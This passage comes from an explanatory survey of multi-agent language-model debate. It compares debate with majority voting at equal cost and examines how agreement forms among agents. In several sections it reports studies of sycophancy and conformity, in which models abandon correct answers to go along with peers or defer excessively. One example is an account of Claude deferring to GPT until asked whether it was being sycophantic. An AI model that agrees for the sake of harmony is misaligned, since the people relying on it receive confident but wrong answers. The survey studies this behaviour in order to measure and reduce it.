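Chang and Chang describe two debates in detail and report that disagreement fell by 96% in one and 86% in the other. They measure it by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two predictions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. For predictions P and Q with average M, it is

½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

with each sum running over the possible answers.

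Such a fall in divergence is not evidence that the agents have moved towards the truth. In the earlier Friedkin-Johnsen example, one round of averaging moved two agents' belief in the right answer from 90% and 30% to 66% and 54%. With two possible answers, this lowers the divergence from 0.30 to 0.01, also a fall of 96%, but the agents' average belief stays at 60%. The divergence would have fallen by the same amount if these had been beliefs in a wrong answer, and it can fall to zero when two agents agree on a wrong answer.

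The mathematical guarantee for MACI also does not cover accuracy. Chang and Chang prove only that, if agents average their beliefs, disagreement does not grow and the debate must end.

The prompt alone produces a good deal of agreement. In a separate check on five topics, Chang and Chang measured disagreement and evidence overlap between two agents at different contentiousness settings. Disagreement in the first round averaged 0.46 with contentiousness at 0.9, and 0.22 at 0.1. In the final round, the overlap between the agents' evidence was 0.34 at the high setting and 0.74 at the low one. When MACI lowers contentiousness, it therefore tends to reduce disagreement and increase overlap, both of which it uses to determine when the debate has finished.

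In the debate with the 96% fall, GPT-4o first put dengue fever at 60%, and Gemini put an unspecified viral infection at 60%. By the third round, both put dengue, the correct diagnosis, at 60%. Gemini had become more specific, but the final answer and confidence were the same as GPT-4o's initial ones.

The other debate is better evidence of an exchange between the models. GPT-4o started with hepatitis C at 40% and hepatitis B at 30%, while Claude started with them at 25% and 35%. Averaging these predictions gives a tie at 32.5%, but after four rounds of debate both models correctly put hepatitis C first, at about 35%. One example is not enough to establish how often debate breaks ties correctly.

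### A test that rewards the centre

Chang and Chang also tried MACI on 619 news articles about political scandals. Democratic and Republican annotators had rated the bias of each article from −2 to 2, and each group tended to see more negative bias in coverage of its own party's scandals. GPT-4o and Claude started with opposed partisan framings and debated the rating. The score was the average distance of the final ratings from 0, the neutral point.

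Democratic annotators' ratings were 0.84 from the centre on average, and Republican annotators' ratings were 0.76. The average of the two groups' ratings was 0.51 from the centre, compared with 0.38 for a debate without a schedule and 0.12 for MACI. Chang and Chang describe the drop from 0.38 to 0.12 as a 68% narrowing of the partisan gap.

A program that gave every article a 0 without reading it would get a perfect score on this test. Some of the articles may be slanted, and a neutral rating of those would be wrong. Two agents that start from opposite positions and conciliate tend to end near the middle whatever the article contains. The test shows that MACI can bring opposed agents to a compromise, but not that the compromise is more accurate than either side's rating.

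Chang's earlier version of this test with EVINCE also showed a sign of conformity. He used two copies of GPT-4 because Claude tended to change its predictions too easily. In a system that treats convergence as progress, an agent that does this can appear to be collaborating well.

### Evidence from outside the project

Edward Chang is an author of all the studies of these three systems described above, and none appears to have been independently replicated. The closest outside evidence is Qian's study of opinion questions, in which the instructed tone could change during a debate. Even with the neutral instruction, agents reported strong agreement with 65–92% of the messages they answered. Newer models may therefore be conciliatory with little prompting.

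Even hostile exchanges rarely changed an agent's choice. In one about university education, Inkling accepted two objections from GPT-5.6 Terra and rewrote part of its reasoning, but kept its answer. A conciliatory phase may likewise change what agents write more than the answers they choose. But Qian's questions had no right answers, so the study can't show whether a schedule improves accuracy.

Chang's experience also suggests that tone is hard to control. In a 2026 interview, *Multi-LLM Agent Collaborative Intelligence. Q&A with Edward Y. Chang, Author*, he describes passing criticism between GPT and Claude while working on the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. He found that too forceful a tone could make the other model either reject valid points or agree with everything. When he suspected that Claude was just deferring to GPT, he asked it whether it was being sycophantic,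 and Claude then removed four unnecessary additions. He considers the human moderator the most critical agent in such a system today, and he thinks a system should report a lasting disagreement instead of forcing a consensus.

### Ending in agreement or with a vote

If agents still disagree when a debate ends, the system needs a rule for choosing an answer. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker et al., 2025) compared seven rules. The agents in each debate were three copies of the same model, either Llama 3 8B or Llama 3 70B, each with a different expert persona. Under the three consensus rules, the debate ended once more than half, more than 66% or all of the agents accepted a solution. With three agents, two are enough to meet either of the first two thresholds.

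Under the four voting rules, the agents talked for three rounds and then voted on their final solutions. Depending on the rule, they cast one vote each, ranked the solutions, divided points among them or approved as many as they liked. The table shows the average for each family of rules, excluding approval voting, which often failed to produce a decision. The single agents reasoned step by step. Reading comprehension is scored by how closely an answer's wording matches the reference answer, and the other tasks by accuracy.

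| Test | 8B alone | 8B, vote | 8B, consensus | 70B alone | 70B, vote | 70B, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| Harder knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
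| Common sense (StrategyQA) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks. With the smaller model, voting led by an average of 13.2 points on reasoning tasks. Most of that lead came from the murder mysteries, and it disappeared with the larger model. The smaller model had failed to follow its instructions on the murder mysteries, both alone and under the consensus rules, so the gap is weak evidence about how debates should end.

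With the larger model, voting kept a large lead in reading comprehension, but voting and consensus rules scored within three points of each other on the other five tests. With the smaller model, consensus did better on questions that the passage did not answer. A single 70B agent beat both on four of the six tests, so the choice of whether to hold a debate often mattered more than the choice of rule for ending it.

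Agents also agreed easily. In the general-knowledge debates with the smaller model, a majority agreed in the first round 80% of the time, and all three agents agreed 60% of the time. Approval voting failed in 59% of those debates because agents tended to approve most of the solutions, which led to ties. By default, the first agent proposed a solution and the others often only improved on it. A rule that stops at the first agreement can therefore end a debate before another agent has proposed an alternative.

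Kaesberg and colleagues tried several remedies on the common-sense questions. Making every agent write its own solution before reading the others' raised accuracy by 3.3 points on average. Under the voting rules, letting agents see only one another's solutions from the previous round, with no further discussion, raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Telling agents to be critical made their answers about as varied as this second remedy did, but raised accuracy by only 1.1 points. Accuracy fell slightly as the agents talked for more rounds before voting.

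These results favour collecting independent answers first and voting if the agents still disagree after a short exchange. If they all agree, a vote would give the same result as the consensus. The opening answers are still worth keeping, because a vote over them takes almost no extra computation. A further check would be most useful when the agreed answer differs from that vote, since the debate has then either corrected the majority or moved it from a right answer to a wrong one.

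## When agreement hides error

A debate can end with every agent agreeing on a wrong answer. *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B debate. The three models answered 4,158 MMLU-Pro questions in eight subjects, then exchanged reasons and confidence levels over three further rounds. They initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and on 469 of these (23.9%) they ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. The rate ranged from 12.1% in maths to 34.8% in law.

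On the other 2,195 questions the models agreed from the start, and 117 of those debates (5.3%) ended in a wrong consensus. A unanimous answer was therefore wrong about one time in four when the models had first disagreed, compared with about one time in twenty when they had not. Models tend to disagree on harder questions, and a vote after the debate was more accurate than a vote without one, so debate did not necessarily cause these errors. But someone who sees only the final answers cannot tell whether the models first disagreed.

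### How a shared mistake spreads

A wrong consensus often begins with a mistake that several agents share. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, describe mathematically how such a mistake can take over a group. In their model, an agent infers an underlying idea from what it reads, such as an interpretation of the question, and writes an answer that fits. The weight it gives to an idea θ is proportional to

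P(θ) × P(x | θ) × P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ)

where x is the question and z₁ to zₙ are the answers it has read.

Suppose an agent, judging from the chest question alone, considers the right reading of "35 fewer" four times as plausible as a wrong reading that leads to 560. Suppose also that a solution giving 560 is twice as likely under the wrong reading as under the right one. After the agent sees one such solution, the right reading is only twice as plausible. After two, the readings are equally plausible, and after five, the wrong one is eight times as plausible. The formula treats each solution as independent evidence. If five copies of one model misread the question for the same reason, the last four solutions add almost no evidence, but the formula gives all five equal weight.

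Estornell and Liu prove that, as the number of similar answers an agent sees grows without limit, its next answer comes to depend only on the idea those answers share, not on the question. They also prove that a group's average accuracy falls as more of its members share a misconception. Adding other models may not help much, because their training data overlap.

In one test, GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral each received 11 answers, and the number that matched was varied. The more answers matched, the more likely the model was to repeat the shared answer. This supports the general idea, but the theorem about similar answers concerns very large groups and doesn't establish how strong the effect is among three agents.

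### From a majority to unanimity

*Who Convinced Whom?* traced how agreement formed among three copies of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B. Among groups that split 2 to 1 at first and were unanimous after three exchanges, 73–83% settled on the initial majority's answer, depending on the model. Settling on the initial majority's answer was also the most common source of unanimous errors.

Indiscriminate copying would produce much the same result, even without strong pressure from the majority. If each agent picked at random from the group's three current answers, including its own, in every exchange, 73% of the groups that became unanimous within three exchanges would settle on the first majority's answer.

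The agreement also lasted. In longer debates, 94–99% of initially divided groups were unanimous by the twelfth round, and few agents were still changing their answers. When agents reconsidered their own answers without reading anyone else's, only about 36% of divided groups were unanimous by the twelfth round.

Debate was slightly more accurate than a vote on the first answers, by 1.2 points for Qwen and Gemma and by an inconclusive 0.5 points for Llama. But it also left the agents unanimously wrong on a larger share of all questions than when they reflected alone, by 3.1 points for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama. Both can happen because agents that reflect alone often still disagree when their majority is wrong, and the disagreement is a sign that the answer may be wrong. After a debate, all three agents may give the same wrong answer.

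Debate can make models more confident in a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues averaged the probabilities that their three models gave to each option. Before the debate, the right answer had an average probability of 2% or less on about one law question in twenty. After three exchanges, the cutoff for the same share of questions was 0.3%, so the group had become surer of its mistakes where it was most wrong. In maths, the cutoff only moved from 25% to 26%.

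### Persuasion, conformity and instability

An agent that changes its answer may have found a better argument, gone along with the others, or simply produced a different answer on the second attempt. When agents reflected alone, about a third of the divided groups still reached unanimity, which gives an idea of how much answers change without outside influence.

Persuasion and conformity are harder to tell apart. *Who Convinced Whom?* examined cases in which an agent changed its answer, and forced the agent to answer immediately after reading the others' messages, before it could write any reasoning. With Qwen, this immediate answer matched the agent's eventual new answer 65.4% of the time in debate and 22.3% of the time when the agent had reflected alone. The difference between debate and reflection was 36 percentage points for Gemma and 17 for Llama. Agents may therefore often decide to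 change their answers before they write their reasons. They had already read the others' arguments, however, and might have found them convincing, so the result does not prove conformity.

Another test measured the influence of arguments and answers separately. Seeing only a peer's final answer multiplied Qwen's odds of choosing it over its own previous answer by about 1.8, while seeing only the peer's reasoning multiplied them by about 3.7. However, a faulty argument can also be influential. The same argument had more influence when its source was described as having a strong record on similar questions.

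*Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested models against peers that gave answers without arguments. The questions had an unstated intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. After a model had answered correctly on its own, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Qwen3.5-4B switched to the wrong answer 8% of the time, Gemma-4-E4B 25%, Qwen3.6-27B 39% and Llama-3.1-8B 90%. This is much closer to conformity than to persuasion, although three matching answers would be reasonable grounds for doubt if the peers had worked independently.

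Ni and Zou also examined the models' internal activity as they gave their second answers, using a method that ranks the words a model is closest to producing. When Qwen3.5-4B gave in, the unstated step (Spain, in the example) ranked among the top 100 words 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated entity did. This gap was 22 points for Qwen3.6-27B, 24 for Gemma and 3 for Llama. Llama's gap rose to 25 points when Ni and Zou hid its earlier answer.

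Some models therefore still work out a step towards the right answer while giving the wrong one. This does not show that they believe the right answer, and it offers no easy way to improve a vote. After one exchange in unscripted debates among copies of each model, choosing the answer with the strongest internal trace was slightly less accurate than counting the stated answers.

### Who corrects a wrong majority

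Stronger models are better at abandoning a wrong answer that most of the group holds. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) used logic puzzles in which each character is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies or a spy who may do either. Teams of three or four agents discussed the characters one at a time and could revise their view of each after hearing the others, so Wu and colleagues could check whether an agent was right before and after each discussion.

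Agents that started in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time with every model. Agents that started in a wrong majority ended up right 34.4% of the time with gemini-2.5-flash and 30.0% with gpt-5-mini, but only 3.6% with gemini-2.5-flash-lite in one of its teams. For a model like that, the discussion mostly confirms the opening vote. Agents rarely overturned a wrong majority, but doing so was more strongly associated with solving the puzzle than any other change of position.

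Wu and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 rate the soundness of the arguments. Agents that followed highly rated arguments, whether their own or another agent's, reached the right answer more than 90% of the time. For agents that did not follow them, the rate was mostly below 55%. Some of this gap may arise because DeepSeek-R1 can solve many of the puzzles itself and would rate arguments for the right answer more highly.

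Good arguments also helped some teams more than others. In the larger puzzles, agents ended up with the right answer 80% of the time after gpt-5-mini gave a highly rated argument, and 93% of the time after the weaker gpt-4.1-mini gave one. Wu and colleagues suggest that weak models cannot recognise a good argument. This fits the results, since gpt-5-mini worked with two weaker models, while gpt-4.1-mini had the strong gemini-2.5-flash as a teammate.

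### What sycophancy does

Sycophancy is excessive agreement for the sake of harmony. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, studied it in five-round debates among copies of Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They looked at disagreements in which at least one agent was right at first, and counted as a "collapse" every case that did not end in unanimous agreement on the right answer. In debates with a judge, a collapse meant that the judge chose a wrong answer. These are the results for copies of Qwen, with a further copy as the judge where there was one:

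| Group | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Collapse | CommonsenseQA accuracy | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.5% | – | 85.5% | – |
| Two agents | 66.6% | 62.7% | 83.6% | 81.7% |
| Two agents and a judge | 71.1% | 45.8% | 86.7% | 41.3% |
| Three agents | 72.1% | 31.7% | 85.6% | 43.4% |
| Three agents and a judge | 72.8% | 36.4% | 86.1% | 50.0% |

The name "collapse" is misleading because the count without a judge includes debates in which one agent kept the right answer and the other never adopted it. Two agents that rarely change their answers can have as high a collapse rate as two sycophantic ones. A third agent or a judge can break such a deadlock, which probably explains much of the improvement over two agents alone.

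Yao and colleagues have better evidence about sycophancy. They had GPT-5-mini rate how far each agent echoed the others instead of reasoning for itself. Across the CommonsenseQA debates, this score correlated at 0.90 with how often agents abandoned right answers. But the two measures overlap, since an agent that switches to another's answer will tend to score higher on both.

Yao and colleagues then used prompts to give each debater one of eight personas, ranging from a "troublemaker" to a "peacemaker". Pairs of Qwen agents did worst on CommonsenseQA when both were peacemakers, but the best pair of personas scored 83.9%, barely above the 83.6% without any persona. Pairs that mixed Qwen and Llama scored between 79.0% and 82.1%. The team recommends combining troublemakers with peacemakers, yet the best Qwen and Llama pair on this test consisted of two troublemakers. Changing the judge's persona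 made little difference.

### Why agents hardly move in some studies

Qian's agents nearly always kept their first choice, while nearly all the divided groups in *Who Convinced Whom?* ended in agreement. The results differ partly because Qian included agents that had agreed from the start, whereas *Who Convinced Whom?* included only groups that began divided. A group split 2 to 1 becomes unanimous if one agent changes its answer. *Who Convinced Whom?* also let the agents continue for 12 rounds, so an agent that resisted at first had many more chances to switch.

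Agents also behave differently depending on whether they can see their own earlier answers. Ni and Zou repeated their test after replacing the model's first answer with a note that it had submitted one. In another version, the model gave no answer before its peers did. The table shows how often each model gave the peers' wrong answer.

| Model | First answer visible | First answer hidden | No first answer |
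|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 89% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 73% | 77% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 36% | 43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 71% | 60% |

A visible answer seems to anchor the two Qwen models and, more weakly, Gemma, but it had the opposite effect on Llama. An experiment in *Who Convinced Whom?* also points to anchoring. Labelling a peer's text as the agent's own previous response, with the wording unchanged, multiplied the agent's odds of choosing the answer in that text by 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Moving the text elsewhere in the prompt had an effect about 40 times smaller.

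The number of peers affects how often a model changes its answer, but more peers don't always have a larger effect. In Ni and Zou's study, a single peer that gave a wrong answer changed a model's answer at most 10% of the time. Three peers changed Gemma's answer 25% of the time, but five changed it only 8% of the time.

Conformity also depends on which step the peers get wrong. When three peers named the wrong country and its capital, Llama conformed 97% of the time and Qwen3.6-27B 49%. When they named the right country but the wrong capital, the rates fell to 8% and 6%. Naming the right country gives the model the step it needs, so an error in a later step may be easier to resist than an error in an earlier one. A conformity rate for language models in general therefore means little without details of the model, the prompt and the peers' messages.

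### Remedies

The simplest safeguard against a debate that spreads a mistake is to use the vote on the models' first answers instead of the debate's result. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, that vote would have been about one point less accurate than debate, but in Choi and colleagues' experiments it was more accurate on average.

Another approach is to filter what agents read. Estornell and Liu kept the answers that differed most from one another and those closest in meaning to the question. They then had a model list and correct the errors in these answers. With six copies of GPT-3.5, this raised accuracy over ordinary debate from 74% to 79% on MMLU and from 63% to 69% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. With six copies of Llama 3 8B, accuracy on arithmetic rose from 33% to 48%. Some of the steps made results worse when used alone. Estornell and Liu did not compare their results with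 those of a vote, and correcting every answer takes extra computation.

*Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) did make that comparison. In its method, another model reads the answers and passes on to the agents, unedited, the ones that disagree most with each other and with the majority. The agents also see the previous vote and a confidence score for each answer. The table gives averages over six tests with four agents. The confidence filter passes on only the more confident half of the answers.

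| Model | First vote | Ordinary debate | Confidence filter | Disagreement filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9% | 52.9% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4% | 54.3% | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3% | 72.2% | 71.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 68.5% | 68.9% | 61.4% | 71.1% |

The gains over the vote range from about one to six points, though these figures may be slightly too high because Nguyen and colleagues report whichever of two debate rounds scored better. Preserving disagreement explains only part of the improvement over ordinary debate. On arithmetic with Qwen2.5-3B, the disagreement filter raised accuracy from 46.3% to 79.7%, but a filter that kept the most similar answers also raised it, to 73.0%.

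If an agent still disagrees at the end of a debate, the system can try to judge whether that agent is right. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) ran debates among GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,754 questions. 686 of the debates ended in a 2–1 split, and the minority was right in 175 of those. The paper trained a small statistical classifier to spot such cases from the debate record, using information such as how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning and whether the minority held its position throughout.

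The classifier corrected 39 wrong majorities and overturned 9 right ones, a net gain of 1.71 percentage points over all the questions. GPT-4o, judging the same debates, corrected more wrong majorities (70) but overturned 94 right ones, a net loss of 1.37 points. He et al. tuned the classifier's cutoff separately for each of the six tests, using the same predictions they scored it on, which inflates the result. The best single cutoff for all six tests gained 1.08 points. On a further 15.7% of the questions, no agent finished with the right answer, so no method of choosing among the final answers could have helped.

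It may be best for the system to refer those questions to a person instead of answering them. Wang and colleagues used questions with known answers to set a minimum average probability for each subject, low enough for the right option to reach it about 95% of the time. The system answers only if exactly one option reaches the minimum. After the final round, this rule blocked 81.9% of the wrong consensuses, but also 31.9% of the right ones. About 4% of the unanimous answers it let through were wrong, compared with 15% of all unanimous answers.

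Results varied greatly by subject. In law, the rule flagged 97.5% of wrong consensuses and 95.9% of right ones, so it referred nearly everything to a person. In maths, it caught only 11.4% of the wrong ones. A simpler rule, which declined whenever the leading option's average probability was below 95%, did about as well overall. It flagged 79.4% of wrong consensuses and 26.8% of right ones.

The opening answers alone would have been almost as informative. Flagging every consensus that began as a disagreement, without using confidence scores, would have caught 80% of the wrong ones but also flagged at least 39% of the right ones.

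## Accuracy against voting at equal cost

A debate always uses more computation than a vote over its opening answers. A fair test gives the other method the same amount of computation, for instance for a vote over more answers or for one longer chain of thought. Otherwise, a higher score for debate may show only that extra computation helps. *PACE* reports, for example, that in Choi and colleagues' experiments the standard form of debate beat a single answer by 4.5 points on average but trailed a vote of five by 3.1.

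### What counts as equal cost

Suppose three agents debate the chest problem for three rounds, with a 100-token question and 400-token solutions. The agents write nine solutions, or 3,600 tokens. Each agent reads the question three times, which adds 900 tokens. In the second and third rounds, each agent also reads the other two agents' solutions, which adds 4,800. The total is 9,300 tokens. One independent answer takes 500 tokens, including the question, so the debate uses as many tokens as 18.6 independent answers.

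*PACE* gives the general formula for this number:

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where K is the number of agents, T the number of rounds and r the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes instead of reads (0.8 here). If every agent rereads all the messages from all earlier rounds, the debate costs as much as 30.6 answers.

Reading is much faster than writing, because a model can process a whole prompt at once but has to write one token at a time. Wunderlich and colleagues therefore measure cost by estimated run time. Under their formulas and hardware assumptions, reading a token takes about a twelfth as long as writing one. The same debate can then be compared with votes of very different sizes:

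| What the test holds equal | Size of the matching vote |
|---|---|
| Number of agents | 3 |
| Tokens written | 9 |
| Estimated run time | about 10 |
| All tokens read and written | about 19 |

Many newer models also write long private reasoning before they answer. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) hold only these reasoning tokens equal, so their comparison doesn't count the text that debaters read.

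Comparing methods at equal spending sometimes gives the same result as comparing them at an equal number of model calls. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) compared repeated independent attempts at programming problems with a single agent that could run and debug its code. The independent attempts solved more problems on both measures.

A test can be informative even if the debate and the vote use different amounts of computation. If the vote uses less and is at least as accurate, there is no need to give it more. If the debate is more accurate than a vote that used less computation, the result is inconclusive, because a larger vote might have been as accurate.

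### Early doubts

Smit and colleagues found in *Should We Be Going MAD?* (2024) that debate did not reliably beat methods such as self-consistency. That year, Qineng Wang and colleagues found that a single agent with a strong prompt came close to the best discussion method.

*PACE* later examined nine studies of debate and other multi-agent systems. The multi-agent system beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these it no longer led when the baseline could draw several samples. Across all 474 comparisons with baselines that were sampled or matched on some resource, the multi-agent systems trailed by 4.2 points on average and led in about a quarter. The average deficit was 5.1 points against sampled baselines with no resource matched, and 1.2 points where the researchers had held some resource equal.

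These averages cannot show how often debate fails in general, because six of the nine studies were designed to test multi-agent systems sceptically, and one of them supplied 140 of the 474 comparisons. Many of the original wins over a single answer were also small enough to be due to chance.

### Four tests from 2026

Newer studies held cost equal more deliberately. One of the largest, *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026), tested 23 openly available models with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. The table gives one main result from each study.

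| Study | Models | Questions | Held equal | Debate | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues | 23 small and medium models | Arithmetic, school maths, general knowledge, common sense | Nine answers | 84.4% | 84.8% (vote) |
| *PACE* | Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | All tokens | 56.7% | 58.1% (vote) |
| Tran and Kiela | Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Questions that need several linked facts | 1,000 reasoning tokens | 38.8% | 41.8% (one long answer) |
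| Wunderlich and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | MMLU-Pro | Run time, up to about 20 times that of one answer | 70.0% | 68.7% (vote) |

Ferreira and colleagues tested small models. They had three copies of each model debate for three rounds and compared the result with a vote over nine separate answers. Each test had 100 questions.

| Test | One answer | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
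| Grade-school maths | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on the last three tests, but it did not beat the vote on any of them. The vote's lead on common sense is the only difference between the two methods that is unlikely to be due to chance. Debate and voting generated almost the same number of tokens, but debate took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens in total. With that many total tokens, voting could have included about 31 answers instead of nine.

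During the debates, agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 4.0%. Nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange. In a separate trial with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one exchange and then stayed level. Debate can therefore improve the agents' answers without being more accurate than a vote, because a vote also removes many individual mistakes.

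Ferreira and colleagues first found debate 1.84 points behind in one set of comparisons, but almost all of this deficit came from a technical fault. Some models wrote so much that the debate exceeded the space set aside for their input and output, so they returned empty answers, which the scoring program counted as wrong. In one case, accuracy rose from 24% to 82% with more space. Rerunning the affected debates cut the deficit to 0.06 points. Earlier studies with tight length limits may have underrated debate for the same reason.

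In the *PACE* experiment, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 questions for three rounds. Each debate used about as many tokens as 22 separate answers. A vote over 16 separate answers used fewer tokens and scored 1.5 points higher than the debate. With only 250 questions, the true difference could be anywhere from 6.5 points in favour of the vote to 3.5 in favour of debate.

The experiment also included a placebo debate, in which every message from another agent came from a debate about a different question. The placebo debate used about as many tokens as the real one and scored 55.0%, only 1.7 points lower, so relevant arguments contributed little for this model. The experiment was also meant to measure the value of longer thinking but could not, because Llama 3.1 8B has no reasoning mode and wrote no more when told to think longer.

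**Equal reasoning.** Tran and Kiela used questions whose answers depend on a chain of facts. In their version of debate, two agents answer, criticise each other's answers and pass everything to a third, which gives the final answer. They split the budget of reasoning tokens between the agents and compared them with one agent that could spend all of it. These are averages over four models and two tests:

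| Reasoning tokens allowed | One agent | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

Debate led only at 100 tokens, which is too few for either method to reason usefully. The single agent's lead peaked at 3 points and shrank to less than one point at the largest budgets. These results are evidence against using debate, but they don't show that it does much harm. They also don't directly measure how debate compares with voting, because Tran and Kiela did not test a majority vote.

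They explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything that one agent has in front of it, and M a message written from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. In principle, then, an agent with all the material can do at least as well as one that sees only messages.

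The theorem assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of the information it has. A real model can overlook a mistake in its own working that a second attempt would expose. Tran and Kiela found some evidence that this limits the theorem. When they replaced 70% of the words in the input with random ones, agents working in sequence did better than a single agent. They did not test debate under this condition.

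The result most favourable to debate comes from Wunderlich and colleagues, who compared methods at equal run time. A single answer scored 64.3% on 1,000 questions. The best vote, over ten samples, reached 68.7%, and more samples brought little improvement. Debate with four agents and two rounds reached 70.0%, and a mixture of agents reached 71.4%.

Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so debate's lead of 1.3 points could easily be chance. Wunderlich and colleagues report each method's best score from many settings. Debate and mixtures of agents have two settings to vary, while voting has one, so those two methods had more chances of a lucky high score. The researchers did find a broadly similar pattern on a second test.

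In the *PACE* experiment, which used the same benchmark, a mixture of agents scored 7.2 points below a vote with the same token budget. The experiment used a much smaller model from the same family and counted every token that the models read. Either difference could explain part of the reversal. A small model may be worse at combining other models' answers, and counting every token read raises the total for methods that involve a lot of reading.

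Using a larger model can improve accuracy more than any of these choices. In tests by Wunderlich and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B scored below 53% with every method, even when it used more computation than the 70B model used for a single answer. The 70B model's single answers scored 64.3%.

### Teams of different models

Debate might do better if the agents were different models, since they would be less likely to share mistakes. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) criticises ordinary debate but recommends mixing models for this reason. According to *PACE*, its experiments did not match the methods on tokens or money. Chen and colleagues reported a gain from discussion for ReConcile, but they similarly compared it with a cheaper method, a vote over the opening answers alone, which cost at most a third as much as the full debate.

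Ferreira and colleagues compared debate with voting at equal cost, using 80 teams of three different models. They compared each team's debate with a vote over nine answers from the same three models. The votes averaged 89.4% accuracy and the debates 88.4%. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance, and a second set of questions gave nearly the same result.

Mixing models did help on knowledge questions, where some teams of weak and middling models beat their best member by at least ten points. In those cases, debate raised accuracy by 13.5 points over the best member, and the vote raised it by 16.4. The gain came from combining different models, and voting was enough to achieve it without debate.

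Mixed teams also overturned a wrong majority more often, in 63.7% of cases compared with 42.9% for copies of one model. They still had no overall lead over voting, perhaps because nine answers from three models produce a wrong majority less often. Teams of four models did as well as their matching votes. One version of these teams beat the vote by 2.8 points on general knowledge, but a single win among so many comparisons is weak evidence.

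Giving copies of one model different personalities is an easier way to make a team more varied. Du and colleagues found that personas improved debate on general knowledge, but in the newer tests they mostly lowered accuracy. Three nearly identical personas caused the largest losses, 4.3 points on school maths and 7.3 on common sense. More varied personas did less harm, so the main problem seems to have been the role-playing itself. Personas had a smaller effect on stronger models.

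### Judges that debate

Language models often evaluate other models' work, for example by choosing the better of two replies. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model debate their verdicts for up to ten rounds, and compared the result with a vote among seven copies. Debate was more accurate in 15 of 22 combinations of model and test, less accurate in six and tied in one.

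Whether debate beat voting depended heavily on the model. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, debate was more accurate on all six tests, by 0.8 to 4.1 points. With the Qwen models, it was less accurate on four of the six. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 7.8 points below voting on BIG-Bench, a collection of reasoning tasks.

This test did not give debate and voting the same amount of compute. A debate that ran to the limit produced at least ten times as many verdicts as the vote and also required a great deal of reading. A vote of 70 might not have been much more accurate than a vote of seven, since copies of one model share many errors, but Hu and colleagues did not check this.

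They also prove that debate beats a vote under certain conditions. Like Estornell and Liu's model, the proof assumes that each reply is separate evidence, which is doubtful when the agents are copies of the same model.

To save computation, Hu and colleagues stopped the debates once the judges' accuracy settled. This usually happened after four to seven rounds, and stopping then lowered accuracy by at most about one point. But the rule depends on how many judges are right, so it needs questions with known answers. To use it in practice, someone would first have to choose the number of rounds on a labelled sample.

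### Debating only after a disagreement

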